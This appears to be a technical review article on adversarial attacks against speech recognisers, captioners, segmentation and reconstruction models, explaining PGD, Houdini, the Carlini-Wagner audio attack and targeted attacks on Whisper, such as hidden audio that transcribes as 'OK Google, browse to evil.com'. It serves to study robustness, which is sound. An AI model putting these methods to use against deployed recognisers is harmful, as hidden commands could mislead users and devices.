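# Adversarial attacks on models that output transcripts, captions, segmentation maps and reconstructed images

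## What are structured-output models, and what counts as a successful attack on one?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate, computed change to the model's input that makes the output wrong, usually with little or no change that a person would notice. Most early research on such attacks concerned image classifiers, which return one label per picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces the first effective gradient-based method to 2013, when two groups found it independently. Structured-output models return something more complex than a single label, such as a transcript, a caption, a map that gives every pixel of a road scene a class, or a picture of the inside of a body. Attacks on these models use much the same methods, but it is harder to define what counts as a successful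 attack.

### Outputs with many parts

A structured output has many interdependent parts, which can be choices from a list, such as letters, or continuous values, such as brightness. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) identifies this interdependence as one of two features of such problems. The other is that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A classifier might choose among 1,000 labels, but a segmentation map with two classes has 1,024 possible versions at ten pixels and about 10³⁰ at a hundred.

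A speech recogniser starts from a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacked DeepSpeech, which takes 16,000 readings a second, cuts them into 50 frames a second and converts each frame to frequencies. A recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame, then computes a probability for each character at each frame. A decoding rule produces the text by merging repeated characters and then dropping a blank symbol, so that "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many frame sequences can produce the same sentence, so the sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those sequences. This scheme, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), is still in use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison that covered 86 recognisers by 27 March 2026, includes CTC models alongside newer ones whose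 decoder is a large language model, which generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before it.

A captioning model also works token by token. An encoder turns the image into a set of vectors. Given the image and the words so far, a decoder then computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats this until it picks an end marker. An early error therefore affects the words that follow. If the caption starts with "a dog" instead of "a man", "riding a bicycle" becomes a much less likely continuation.

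Segmentation models usually have no such chain. The network scores each class at each pixel and assigns the pixel the class with the highest score. *Learning Deep Structured Models* (2014) treats this as the easy case of structured prediction because, with no links between the output variables, a program can pick the best value for each one separately. The pixels still depend on one another in a looser sense, since their scores come from the same layers and from overlapping patches of the image. A single perturbation can therefore change thousands of labels together.

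A scan reconstructor turns a scanner's raw measurements into an image. An MRI scanner records samples of the image's spatial frequencies, and a CT scanner records how much X-ray the body absorbs along many lines. The forward model is the known physics that turns the body into these measurements, and reconstruction has to run it backwards. To shorten a scan or lower the dose, a hospital can collect fewer measurements, but then many different images fit the data equally well. A learned reconstructor chooses among them using patterns from past scans. This is useful, but it can also produce a hallucination, meaning plausible content that the input does not support.

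### The perturbation and its budget

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input that someone designs to cause a mistake although it resembles a valid input to a human. If $x$ is the original input, the adversarial example is $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. The budget $\epsilon$ is a limit on the size of $\delta$, and "size" nearly always means one of two norms:

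$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm combines the changes across the whole input, while the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel or audio sample. In an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Turning one black pixel white also gives an L2 norm of 1, but an L-infinity norm of 1. An L2 budget of 1 therefore allows both changes, while an L-infinity budget of 0.01 allows only the first.

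Neither norm measures what people perceive, and audio researchers tend to prefer decibels. Carlini and Wagner compared the perturbation's peak with the recording's peak and reported a mean of −31 dB for their basic attack. A level in decibels corresponds to an amplitude ratio of $10^{\text{dB}/20}$, so −31 dB is $10^{-1.55}$, or about 2.8% of the recording's peak. If the recording peaks at 10,000 on the 16-bit scale, the perturbation peaks at around 280.

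Other papers give a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which has the opposite sign and usually compares total energy instead of peaks. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, define it as

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\|x\|_2^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2\right)$$

and hold their attacks to 20 dB, which means that the speech has 100 times the energy of the perturbation and, on average, ten times its amplitude. It is tempting to flip the sign and read −31 dB as an SNR of 31. That does not work in general, because a brief click and a steady hiss can share a peak and differ enormously in energy.

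### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack seeks one output that the attacker has chosen in advance, and an untargeted attack seeks any wrong output. The difference is much larger for structured outputs than for single labels, because almost any disturbance will produce an error somewhere in a structured output. Carlini and Wagner therefore dismiss untargeted attacks on speech recognition, since making a recogniser misspell "sentence" as "sentense" is of little use. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) used a targeted attack to make a segmentation model return a map in the shape of a cartoon minion for an ordinary-looking photograph.

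Researchers usually classify attacks by what the attacker knows, as white-box or black-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which show how the output would shift with each small change to the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or not even those. Vassilev and colleagues add a grey zone between the two, which includes attackers who know the model's architecture but not its trained parameters. White-box attacks assume a lot about what the attacker knows, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that studying them tests a system and its defences against the worst plausible adversary.

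An attacker without access to the gradients can estimate them by sending the model many queries and using the scores it returns. Or the attacker can compute a white-box attack on a substitute model and try the result on the real one. The attack transfers if it works on the real model too.

A universal perturbation is computed once and works on many different inputs, so the attacker does not need to know the input in advance. Xie and colleagues classify speech attacks by how much of the input the attacker knows. Some attackers have the complete recording, some have heard only the first seconds of a live sentence, and some have heard nothing and must use a universal perturbation. This is separate from knowledge of the model, so an attack can be white-box even when the attacker has heard none of the speech.

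### The optimisation problem, and one step of it

Write $f$ for the model, $y$ for the correct output and $L$ for a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from $y$. The basic untargeted attack is then

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $p$ is 2 or infinity. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen output $t$ and minimises the loss instead. For now $L$ can be any differentiable loss; the measures that people care about, such as the number of wrong words, mostly have no useful gradient, so attackers optimise a surrogate loss in their place.

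Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to attack this problem. In the L-infinity form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, one step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the input to within the budget. Suppose a pixel began at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.02. After one step the pixel stands at 0.52. The attacker computes the gradient again and finds that the loss would still rise if the pixel got brighter, so the step takes it to 0.54. The budget only allows values from 0.47 to 0.53, and the projection puts the pixel back at 0.53. Every other pixel gets the same treatment in the same step, some upwards and some downwards, and then the cycle repeats. (For an L2 budget the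 attacker usually moves along the gradient itself and, if $\delta$ has grown too long, shrinks the whole of it to length $\epsilon$.)

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst case on two small image-classification datasets, restarting it from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses, so they conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. That result can't safely be assumed to hold for models that output sentences. Xie and colleagues ran PGD on complete recordings as a reference point for their live attack, and in every configuration without a delay, their trained generator did more damage than PGD under the same 20 dB limit. A PGD result is therefore best read as a lower bound on the damage possible within the budget.

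Some papers fix the result and minimize the perturbation instead. Carlini and Wagner choose an exact target sentence and look for the quietest perturbation that produces it. Studies of this type report how small $\delta$ was, whereas studies with a fixed budget report how bad the output became, so their results can't be compared directly.

### Measuring the damage

For transcripts the strictest measure is exact match: the output equals the target sentence or it doesn't. The usual graded measure is word error rate (WER),

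$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{deleted} + \text{inserted words}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

Suppose someone says "turn the lights off" and the recogniser outputs "turn the light on". Two of the four words are wrong, so the WER is 50%. Both errors count equally, although only changing "off" to "on" reverses the command. WER can also exceed 100%. If "stop" is transcribed as "do not stop", the two inserted words are divided by the one word spoken, giving a WER of 200%.

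WER also depends on scoring conventions. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) criticises WER for its strict matching and its sensitivity to casing and small differences of wording. Evaluators address part of this problem by normalising the text before scoring. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes the June 2026 version of the Open ASR Leaderboard's normaliser, which lowercases everything, strips punctuation and standardises numbers and contractions. The averaging method also affects the result. At its strongest setting, the attack by Xie and colleagues raised WER from 2.05% to 35.63% when they pooled the errors over all words, but the mean of the per-sentence rates was 49.6%.

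Segmentation papers mostly report mean intersection over union (mIoU). A class's intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over all classes. If a scene has 8 road pixels and 2 pedestrian pixels, and a model labels all ten as road, pixel accuracy is 80%. The IoU is 8/10, or 80%, for road and 0/2, or 0%, for pedestrian, so the mIoU is 40%, which reflects the missing pedestrian much better. With twenty classes, though, missing the pedestrian can lower mIoU by little more than five points, because the pedestrian class is only a twentieth of the average and, if it covers few pixels, the class that absorbs them loses only a little of its own overlap.

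Caption scores compare the model's sentence with sentences people wrote for the same image. BLEU counts shared runs of one to four words, CIDEr gives less weight to phrases that are common in captions for all sorts of images, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations the sentences mention. These scores suit untargeted attacks, where a falling score shows that the caption describes the image less accurately.

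Three measures are common for reconstructed images. Normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE) is the typical pixel error divided by a measure of the reference image's scale, though papers differ on which measure they use. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error (MSE) in decibels as $10\log_{10}(\text{MAX}^2/\text{MSE})$, where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and a higher result is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. SSIM can also measure how much an attacker changed the input. Cisse and colleagues used it to show how little they had altered their photographs, with values above 0.99.

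PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM can all look good even when the reconstruction contains an error that a doctor would care about. For example, a reconstruction of a 100 by 100 pixel scan, with brightness from 0 to 1, might erase a 4 by 4 pixel lesion and get each of those pixels wrong by 0.5. The mean squared error is then 0.0004 and the PSNR is 34 dB. An error of 0.02 at every pixel, which is barely visible and harmless, gives the same PSNR and NRMSE. SSIM does fall around the lesion, but averaging over the whole image dilutes the drop.

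### Why "success rate" is not one quantity

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, either to any other label or to the one the attacker wanted. Structured outputs have no single equivalent test, and researchers use different tests for different tasks.

| Task | Usual evidence for an untargeted attack | Usual evidence for a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | WER rises | The transcript equals the chosen sentence |
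| Captioning | Caption scores fall | The caption equals the chosen sentence, or contains chosen words |
| Segmentation | mIoU falls | Most pixels match the chosen map |
| Scan reconstruction | Output error grows far more than the input change | A chosen detail appears or disappears |

Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success, meaning that every transcript matched its target exactly. A transcript with 39 of 40 characters right would have counted as a failure. A segmentation attack that gets 97.5% of its pixels right would count as close to perfect, unless the other 2.5% were the pedestrian the attacker wanted to hide.

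An attacker may try to make a captioning model produce a whole chosen sentence or only include a chosen keyword, which is far easier. Two captioning papers can therefore both report a 90% success rate for quite different results.

Success is harder to define for scan reconstruction, because the output is continuous and changes whenever the input does. Some sensitivity is necessary, since a reconstructor that did not respond to small differences in the measurements would also leave out small lesions. A "success rate" therefore depends on a chosen threshold, either for how much larger the output change must be than the input change, or for when a radiologist would read the image differently.

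## How can an attacker optimise a whole sentence or map at once?

Projected gradient descent needs a loss that changes slightly when the input changes slightly, but word error rate (WER) changes in jumps. Suppose someone says "turn the lights off", and the recogniser gives that sentence a probability of 0.6 and "turn the lights on" a probability of 0.4. A small perturbation moves these to 0.58 and 0.42, but the transcript is the same. The WER stays at 0 until "on" overtakes "off", and then it jumps to 25%. The gradient of the WER is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the input.

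mIoU has the same problem, because a pixel's label changes only when another class overtakes the current one. So does the usual measure in pose estimation, where a model marks the positions of a person's joints in a photograph. A joint counts as correct if the model places it within half a head's size of the true position, and a shift inside that circle changes nothing.

Attackers therefore rely on surrogate losses. In plain classification, theory closely links these losses to accuracy, but Cisse and colleagues point out that no comparable guarantee existed for the losses used in structured tasks, including the CTC loss. An attacker who raised the training loss could not be sure of raising the WER too. In 2017 they proposed Houdini, a surrogate loss that includes the task's own performance measure.

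### How Houdini works

Houdini needs a model that gives a score $g(x, y)$ to every possible output $y$ for the input $x$, and returns the output $\hat{y}$ with the highest score. Wiyatno and colleagues spell out what the score is in each task. In pose estimation it is the product of the model's confidences in a set of joint positions, in segmentation the product of the class probabilities over all pixels, and in speech recognition the probability of the transcript. Write $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$ for the task loss, meaning the measure the attacker wants to make worse, such as WER. Houdini is then

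$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma \sim N(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\,\big] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

The first factor is the probability that $\gamma$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, exceeds the true output's score minus the predicted output's score. Since a probability is at most 1, Houdini is a lower bound on the task loss.

For example, a wrong prediction might have a task loss of 0.4 and a score gap of −1, meaning the model scores the wrong output one unit above the correct one. A standard normal draw exceeds −1 with probability 0.841, so Houdini is 0.841 × 0.4, or about 0.336. If the gap widens to −2, Houdini rises to 0.391. At −3 it is above 0.399, and it approaches 0.4 as the gap keeps growing.

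The random draw is there to make the loss smooth. An older surrogate, the structured probit loss, adds random noise to the model's parameters, runs the model and averages the task loss over many such runs. Cisse and colleagues estimate that a stable gradient takes hundreds to thousands of runs per step. Houdini puts the noise on the score gap instead, where the average has an exact formula. With $\delta_g = g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y})$ for the gap,

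$$\ell_H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_{\delta_g}^{\infty} e^{-v^2/2}\,dv \;\cdot\; \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

The gap appears only as the lower limit of the integral, so differentiating with respect to it returns the integrand with a minus sign. The gap grows with the true output's score and shrinks with the predicted output's score. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x \ell_H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\delta_g^2/2}\; \ell(\hat{y}, y)\,\big[\nabla_x\, g(x,\hat{y}) - \nabla_x\, g(x,y)\big]$$

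In the example, the factor in front of the brackets is 0.242 × 0.4, or about 0.097. Each step raises the score of the wrong output and lowers the score of the right one, and ordinary backpropagation computes both gradients. Wiyatno and colleagues note that this direction is useful even when a step doesn't change the task loss.

When the attack starts from a clean input that the model gets right, $\hat{y}$ equals $y$, so the task loss and the gradient are both 0. The attacker therefore replaces $\hat{y}$ with another output, such as the one with the second-highest score. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises Houdini for the desired output, as with any other loss.

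The task loss also has less influence than the idea suggests, because it enters the gradient only as a positive multiplier. A PGD step under an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so with a single rival output the step is the same whether that rival has a WER of 40% or 90%. The task loss does affect the choice of rival and, when an attack adds up several Houdini terms, their relative weights. The scale of the scores also matters. Doubling every score leaves all predictions unchanged but turns a gap of −1 into −2.

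### What the 2017 experiments found

Cisse and colleagues compared Houdini with each model's own training loss on three tasks. For pose estimation, they attacked an Hourglass network, then among the best available, on 3,000 validation images from the MPII dataset. The network produces a heatmap for each joint, and its training loss is the mean squared error of those heatmaps. For Houdini's rival prediction at each joint, they used the highest-scoring position that would count as wrong. After 100 iterations, Houdini had cut the share of correct joints from 89.4% to 0.57%, compared with 24.12% for the training loss. Their preprint reported zero for Houdini. The choice of rival probably explains much of the difference, since an attack can raise the mean squared error by changing a heatmap without moving its peak.

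The wrong poses still looked plausible. In the preprint, Cisse and colleagues describe them as the usual mistakes of pose-estimation systems, such as swapping left and right limbs or combining joints from several people. Their targeted attacks made the network return a lying-down pose for a standing person.

The segmentation attack targeted the Dilation10 network on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The size of the perturbation, called perceptibility, is the root-mean-square change per pixel. The table gives perceptibility when half the joints are correct or the mIoU has halved, and again at the end of the run, when the attack has converged or reached 300 iterations.

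| Attack | Halfway: training loss | Halfway: Houdini | End: training loss | End: Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

In the untargeted attack, Houdini halved the mIoU with about 30% less perturbation than the training loss needed. The advantage is much smaller in some of the other comparisons, and it disappears by the end of the run in the targeted segmentation attack. A conference reviewer of the paper by Cisse and colleagues thought the gain was clear in speech but saw no large difference in the image tasks. None of these figures is the smallest perturbation that would have worked, because, as *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation*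 (2022) points out, Houdini maximises a surrogate within a fixed budget and does not search for a minimum.

The speech experiment used a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2, with a WER of 12% on clean recordings. Cisse and colleagues attacked all 2,620 segments of the clean LibriSpeech test set, a collection of read audiobooks, under four L-infinity budgets. The rival output was always "Forty Two".

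| Budget ε | WER, CTC loss | WER, Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

This is the strongest result for Houdini, although the absolute error rates look odd. At the largest budget, only 12% of characters were wrong, yet nearly every word was. English text has roughly 18 words per 100 characters, and a wrong character makes one word wrong, or two if it is a space. Twelve wrong characters would have to fall on spaces very often to affect nearly all 18 words. The difference between the two losses is probably more reliable than either column alone.

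In the ABX listening test, about 100 people heard the original and altered versions of a clip, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. At least nine people judged each of the 100 clips. They were right 53.73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Cisse and colleagues conclude that the difference is not statistically significant, but this is debatable. With 900 independent judgements, pure guessing would land within about 3.3 points of 50% in 95% of cases, and 53.73% is just outside that range. The effect is small in any case, but the same conference reviewer heard a buzzing sound in the submitted audio files and suspected it came from the step that turns a spectrogram back into audio.

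The 53.73% result in the listening test also comes from the smallest budget. The same figure appears in a comparison with the probit loss at ε = 0.05, where listeners identified every probit example. The quiet attack is therefore the one with a WER of 46.5%, and the listening test does not support calling the attack with a WER of 96.1% inaudible.

In a black-box test, Cisse and colleagues played some altered clips to an Android phone running Google Voice. The phone had transcribed the original clip of a sentence beginning "Her bearing was graceful and animated" almost correctly, but it transcribed the altered clip as "Mary was grateful then admitted". Cisse and colleagues print two such cases and don't say how many clips they tried, so the test shows that an attack can transfer to a commercial recogniser, but not how often it does.

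### Adding up ordinary losses instead

A simpler option is to keep the training loss and add it up over the parts of the output. For a sentence with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_R$ this is

$$L = -\sum_{r=1}^{R} \log P(a_r \mid a_1, \dots, a_{r-1},\, x)$$

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses this loss to attack models that answer questions about images. Each term is the probability of one token, assuming the model has already produced the tokens before it, so the attacker gets a gradient for every position at once without generating a sentence. For a segmentation map, the sum runs over pixels, and each term is the negative log-probability of the pixel's class. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, call this a natural choice because it mirrors how developers train these models.

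Most later attacks use a loss of this kind, partly because the training code already contains it. It also doesn't require a rival output or a score for a complete wrong answer.

A stronger reason applies to targeted attacks, where a low enough loss guarantees success. If the summed loss of the chosen sentence falls below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the sentence has a probability above one half. Every token in it must also have a probability above one half, so a decoder that picks the most likely token each time will output exactly that sentence. An attacker who can push the loss that low mostly no longer has to worry that the surrogate will diverge from the real measure.

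Untargeted attacks have no such guarantee, because the sum can grow without any new errors. Suppose a pixel is already wrong and the probability of its true class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The sum rises by 4.6 and the map stays the same. If the probability for another pixel falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in a scene with two classes, its label changes, but the sum rises by only 0.4. An attacker who maximises the sum can therefore use most of the budget on pixels that are already wrong. According to Matyasko and colleagues, slow early attacks of this type led researchers to believe, wrongly, that segmentation models were inherently more robust than classifiers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise argues that surrogate-based attacks in general tend to overestimate robustness.

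Later segmentation attacks mostly kept the sum over pixels and changed the weight of each pixel. Choosing weights that target the task's own measure can make an attack stronger, as *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) showed for mIoU. Researchers usually compute mIoU over a whole test set, so an attacker working on one image cannot optimise it directly. But a class's IoU can never exceed the share of its true pixels that the model labels correctly, because IoU has the same numerator and adds false alarms to the denominator. The average of that share over all classes is therefore an upper bound on mIoU, and it can be written as a sum over pixels in which rare classes weigh more. An attack that used these weights, and also skipped pixels that were already wrong, reached the lowest mIoU of five single attacks in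 15 of 18 settings.

For speech, *SoundBreak* (2026) compared how much seven attack objectives damaged transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They raised WER by between 3.6 and 97.2 percentage points. The most damaging objective, a language-modelling loss, also produced by far the loudest perturbation, with about 14 times the energy of the speech (an SNR of −11.5 dB). An objective that acted on the audio encoder's internal representation did nearly as much damage (95.9 points) at −1.8 dB. Both perturbations were louder than the speech, so neither result is much evidence about attacks that people would not notice.

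### Targeted attacks on speech

Houdini did worst when Cisse and colleagues tried to make the recogniser write a chosen sentence. They altered the audio in rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. The transcript moved towards targets that sounded similar to the original, but when the target sounded very different, the transcript was wrong without coming to resemble it. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target "a green thank saint frenzier" produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which would fail an exact-match test even though the target sounded similar.

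They concluded that targeted attacks are much harder on speech recognisers than on vision systems. About six months later, Carlini and Wagner overturned this conclusion by using the ordinary CTC loss to make a recogniser output any sentence they chose.

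## Can a recording be altered so that a recogniser writes a chosen sentence?

An attacker who has white-box access and can feed an altered file straight into the recogniser can usually make it write a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner first showed this on DeepSpeech in 2018.

### How CTC scores a sentence

DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which many alignments, each a choice of one symbol per frame, can produce the same text. If a clip has three frames and "–" stands for the blank, "ab" has five alignments: aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab. The probability of a sentence $p$ adds up the products of the frame probabilities over all its alignments $\pi$:

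$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p}\; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of symbol $\pi_i$ at frame $i$. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. A real clip has far too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum quickly by reusing partial results. The attacker can therefore get a gradient for the whole sentence without assigning each letter to a frame.

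Finding the most probable sentence would take too long, so recognisers approximate it. Greedy decoding takes the top symbol in each frame. Beam search keeps several candidates and compares their total probabilities. The two methods can disagree. Suppose a clip has two frames, each giving "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank (–) 0.6. The most probable single alignment is two blanks, at 0.36, so greedy decoding writes nothing. But "a" has three alignments (aa, a– and –a), totalling 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64, so beam search writes "a".

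### The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech

To find a quiet perturbation that produces the target sentence $t$, Carlini and Wagner minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

where $\text{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak, and $c$ sets how much the sentence matters compared with the size of the perturbation. The bound $\tau$ starts high, which makes the problem easy. Once the attack has found a solution, the attacker lowers $\tau$ and continues from there until the search finds no further solution. Minimising the peak directly works badly, because only the loudest sample affects it at any moment and the search tends to oscillate.

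The attack backpropagates the loss through the network and the frequency conversion to the raw samples, and each step adjusts the whole clip at once. Earlier work on hidden voice commands built its audio one frame at a time.

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Mozilla's Common Voice dataset and chose ten wrong sentences at random as targets for each. They only used targets short enough for the clip to produce in theory, since DeepSpeech writes at most one character per frame of audio. An attack succeeded only if the transcript matched the target exactly. They fed the altered file directly to the model, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between.

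The attack succeeded for every pair. The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the recording's peak, and 95% of them fell between −45 dB (0.6% of the peak) and −15 dB (18%). Each extra character in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when the card generated ten at once.

A single large step along the sign of the gradient, which often fools image classifiers, did not produce the target. The loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off. In the example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript matched the target once the CTC loss dropped below 10. The target's probability was then only about 1 in 22,000, but this was enough because every other sentence was even less probable.

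### Stopping once a symbol has won

The CTC loss keeps falling after the target has won, so an attack that goes on minimising it uses some of the perturbation for nothing. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already writes "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but the CTC loss also rewards making the "A" more certain. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage with a margin loss for each frame:

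$$\ell(y,t) = \max\Big(\max_{t' \neq t}\, y_{t'} - y_t,\; 0\Big)$$

If "D" has a probability of 0.3 and "X" has 0.5, the loss is 0.2. Once "D" rises to 0.45 and "X" falls to 0.40, the loss is 0, and only the frames where another symbol still leads affect the next step. Both the preprint and the published version of Carlini and Wagner's paper print the two terms in the opposite order. In that order, the loss would be zero while the target trails and positive once it leads, so minimising it would work against the attacker. Their loss for silence has the same error.

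The margin loss requires a target symbol for each frame. In the first stage, the attacker finds these symbols by running the CTC attack and taking the top symbol in every frame, then keeps that alignment fixed. The second stage starts from the first stage's perturbation and makes it quieter. Each frame also gets its own weight $c_i$ in place of the single $c$, because some characters are harder to produce than others, and a weight large enough for the hardest would be needlessly large for the rest.

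This lowered the mean to −38 dB, less than half the amplitude of the first attack, but it guaranteed the exact target sentence only under greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match the target exactly. This happens because, as in the two-frame example above, the most probable symbols in each frame can spell one sentence while another sentence has a higher total probability.

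The same approach made the recogniser transcribe music as speech and speech as silence. All the levels in the table are means except the one for silence.

| Task | Perturbation's peak relative to the recording's | As a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, for greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
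| Speech to text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The easiest target was silence, where the recogniser writes nothing. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, because the attacker can make the recogniser ignore sounds that the chosen sentence doesn't need and keep those that nearly fit. In a short recording, the attacker has to create the missing sounds.

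Random noise too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording was enough to destroy the false transcript produced by these minimal perturbations. Carlini and Wagner could make an example that survived such noise by allowing about 10 dB more perturbation, and one that survived MP3 compression by allowing about 15 dB more, or between five and six times the amplitude.

### Whisper

Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of speech and handles background noise unusually well. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether that robustness also protects it against deliberate perturbations. Their untargeted attack ran PGD on 75 LibriSpeech utterances. Their targeted attack adapted the Carlini and Wagner attack by replacing the CTC loss with the summed token loss, and always targeted the sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

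The targeted attack had trouble at first because the first token was particularly hard to change. Olivier and Raj gave it extra weight in the loss for a sentence of $R$ tokens:

$$L = \frac{1}{R+\lambda}\Big[(1+\lambda)\,L_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{R} L_i\Big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the first token counts double, so in a ten-token sentence its share of the loss rises from 10% to 18%. They don't say why the first token is so hard. A likely reason is that the decoder predicts each later token partly from the ones before it. After "OK Google, browse", it already favours "to", but for "OK" the attacker can only use the audio.

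| Model | Clean WER | WER under untargeted attack (SNR 35 dB) | Targeted success | Mean SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny, English-only | 3.4% | 99.0% | 94.1% | 41.3 dB |
| base, English-only | 3.0% | 92.8% | 100% | 38.7 dB |
| small, English-only | 1.9% | 67.2% | 82.4% | 40.0 dB |
| medium, English-only | 1.7% | 52.9% | 76.5% | 40.5 dB |
| tiny | 5.8% | 103% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
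| base | 3.4% | 90.3% | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| small | 2.0% | 75.4% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 1.5% | 49.5% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| large | 1.6% | 45.3% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

Larger models made fewer errors under the untargeted attack, but even the largest had a WER of 45.3% when the speech had about 3,000 times the energy of the perturbation. White noise with as much energy as the speech did less harm, giving a WER of 32.6%. Olivier and Raj also attacked a model similar in size to Whisper small but trained only on LibriSpeech. Its WER under attack was 75.9%, almost the same as Whisper small's, but its WER under white noise was much higher, at 89.1% compared with 52.0%. Whisper's much larger training set protected it from random noise but apparently not from an untargeted attack.

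The targeted results are much less certain, because Olivier and Raj ran this slow attack (about 25 minutes per utterance on the medium model) on only 17 utterances. A success rate of 82.4% is 14 out of 17, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 96%. The lowest rate, 9 out of 17, has an interval of about 28% to 77%. The intervals overlap, so we can't tell from the table which model resists targeted attacks best.

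Olivier and Raj write that a targeted attack counts as a success only above an SNR of 30 dB, yet the successful attacks on the two largest models average 29.5 and 26.6 dB. Both averages would be above 30 dB if every success had met this threshold, so Olivier and Raj probably did not apply it to these models. The perturbation's amplitude relative to the signal is more than four times as large at 26.6 dB as at 40 dB. The large model and the English-only small model therefore have the same success rate, 82.4%, at very different noise levels.

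Multilingual Whisper models can also fail before transcription starts. Unless the user specifies a language, the model first detects one by ordinary classification, with one label per clip. Olivier and Raj used 30 steps of PGD, at an SNR of 45 dB, to make the medium model detect a target language (English, Tagalog or Serbian) in recordings of seven languages. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, WER rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mix of the true and target languages. For Italian and English, two of the best-represented languages, WER rose by 16 to 60 points when the target language differed from the true one.

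They also trained a single universal 30-second perturbation on 70 sentences to make the model identify speech as Serbian. On new recordings, it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in all seven languages. Specifying the language in advance should prevent this attack, because the model then skips language detection.

### Recognisers in 2025 and 2026

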